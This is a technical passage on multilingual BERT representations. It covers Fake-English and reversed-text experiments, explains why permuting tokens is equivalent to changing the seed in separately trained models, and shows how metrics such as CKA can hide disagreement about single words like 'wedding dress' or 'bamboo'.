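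Dufter and Schütze (2020), in *Identifying Elements Essential for BERT's Multilinguality*, avoided this problem by reversing the sentences, which keeps neighbouring words together. They trained very small BERT models on English and Fake-English versions of the New Testament, with five seeds per condition. Their score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how often a word or sentence is closest to its counterpart in the other language. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts hidden words in new text, so lower is better.

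| Condition | Multilinguality score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| English and Fake-English | 0.70 | 217 |
| Separate position vectors for each language | 0.30 | 216 |
| Fake-English reversed | 0.01 | 209 |
| Each language gets a different half of the text | 0.25 | 383 |

Reversing one language destroys the correspondence even though the model predicts both languages as well as before. Using different texts also reduces it considerably, but perplexity rises too, which shows that the models were worse in general, so the cause is less clear. Changing the subject matter seems to do less harm in larger models. When Wu and colleagues used general web text instead of Wikipedia for the second language, average accuracy on inference fell by only 1.4 points, while scores for recognising names fell by 6.2 points.

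All these experiments train one model on two languages. For models trained separately, one can work out the effect of changing the tokens without an experiment. BERT uses a token's number only to look up its vector, so renumbering the tokens and moving their vectors to match changes nothing, just as reordering the heads in a layer changes nothing. Since the initial vectors are all drawn from the same random distribution, training a BERT on Fake-English is equivalent to training one on English with a different seed. On average, the Fake-English and English models would differ by exactly the seed baseline.

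Nearly the same argument applies to reversed text. BERT can attend in both directions and looks up a learned vector for each position, so reversing every sentence amounts to reversing the table of position vectors, at least if all inputs have the same length. A change that ruins the alignment between languages in a bilingual BERT might therefore make almost no difference between two BERTs trained separately. Reversal would matter for a decoder, which can attend only to the left. Dufter and Schütze's results identify what makes a single network put two languages in the same coordinates, which separate models never do.

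Fake-English could still be useful in the design of Mukherjee and colleagues. A model trained on English and then Fake-English gets as much English and as much total training as one trained on English and then Chinese, and it has to store as many languages. The second half of its training repeats English grammar and associations under other names but adds no new ones. If "wedding dress" moved just as far in this model, the cause could not be anything particular to Chinese.

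### Why well-aligned models can disagree about a single concept

Similarity scores and fitted maps average over all words and directions, so they can hide large differences in a few. Suppose two models represent words along 100 equally strong directions. The words' positions match exactly along 99 of these but are unrelated along the last, which separates white from red. Ignoring chance correlations, CKA is 0.99, and the two models' vectors for the same word have an average cosine similarity of about 0.99. Nearly every word would be closest to its counterpart in the other model. Yet one model could place "wedding dress" at the white end and the other at the red end.

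The average error can hide disagreement on a few unusual words in the same way. If two models agree exactly on 2,990 of 3,000 words and completely disagree on the other ten, the average error hardly changes, although those ten words may have entirely different neighbours in the two models.

Neighbour scores from one study suggest that models often disagree about a term's nearest neighbours even when both are trained only on English. Mukherjee and colleagues compared each term's 25 nearest neighbours in pairs of models, with a score of 1 meaning complete disagreement. For contextual activations, the average score was 0.77 between two English-only models and 0.79 between a bilingual and an English-only model. Some terms, including "vegan", "bamboo" and "espresso", scored above 0.99 in the bilingual comparisons. Phrases such as "extended mother" and "extended father" were the most consistent,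 at about 0.33, perhaps because phrases with the same first word stay close together in any model. If a Chinese and an English model give "bamboo" different neighbours, it would therefore be premature to attribute the difference to culture without also comparing two English models.
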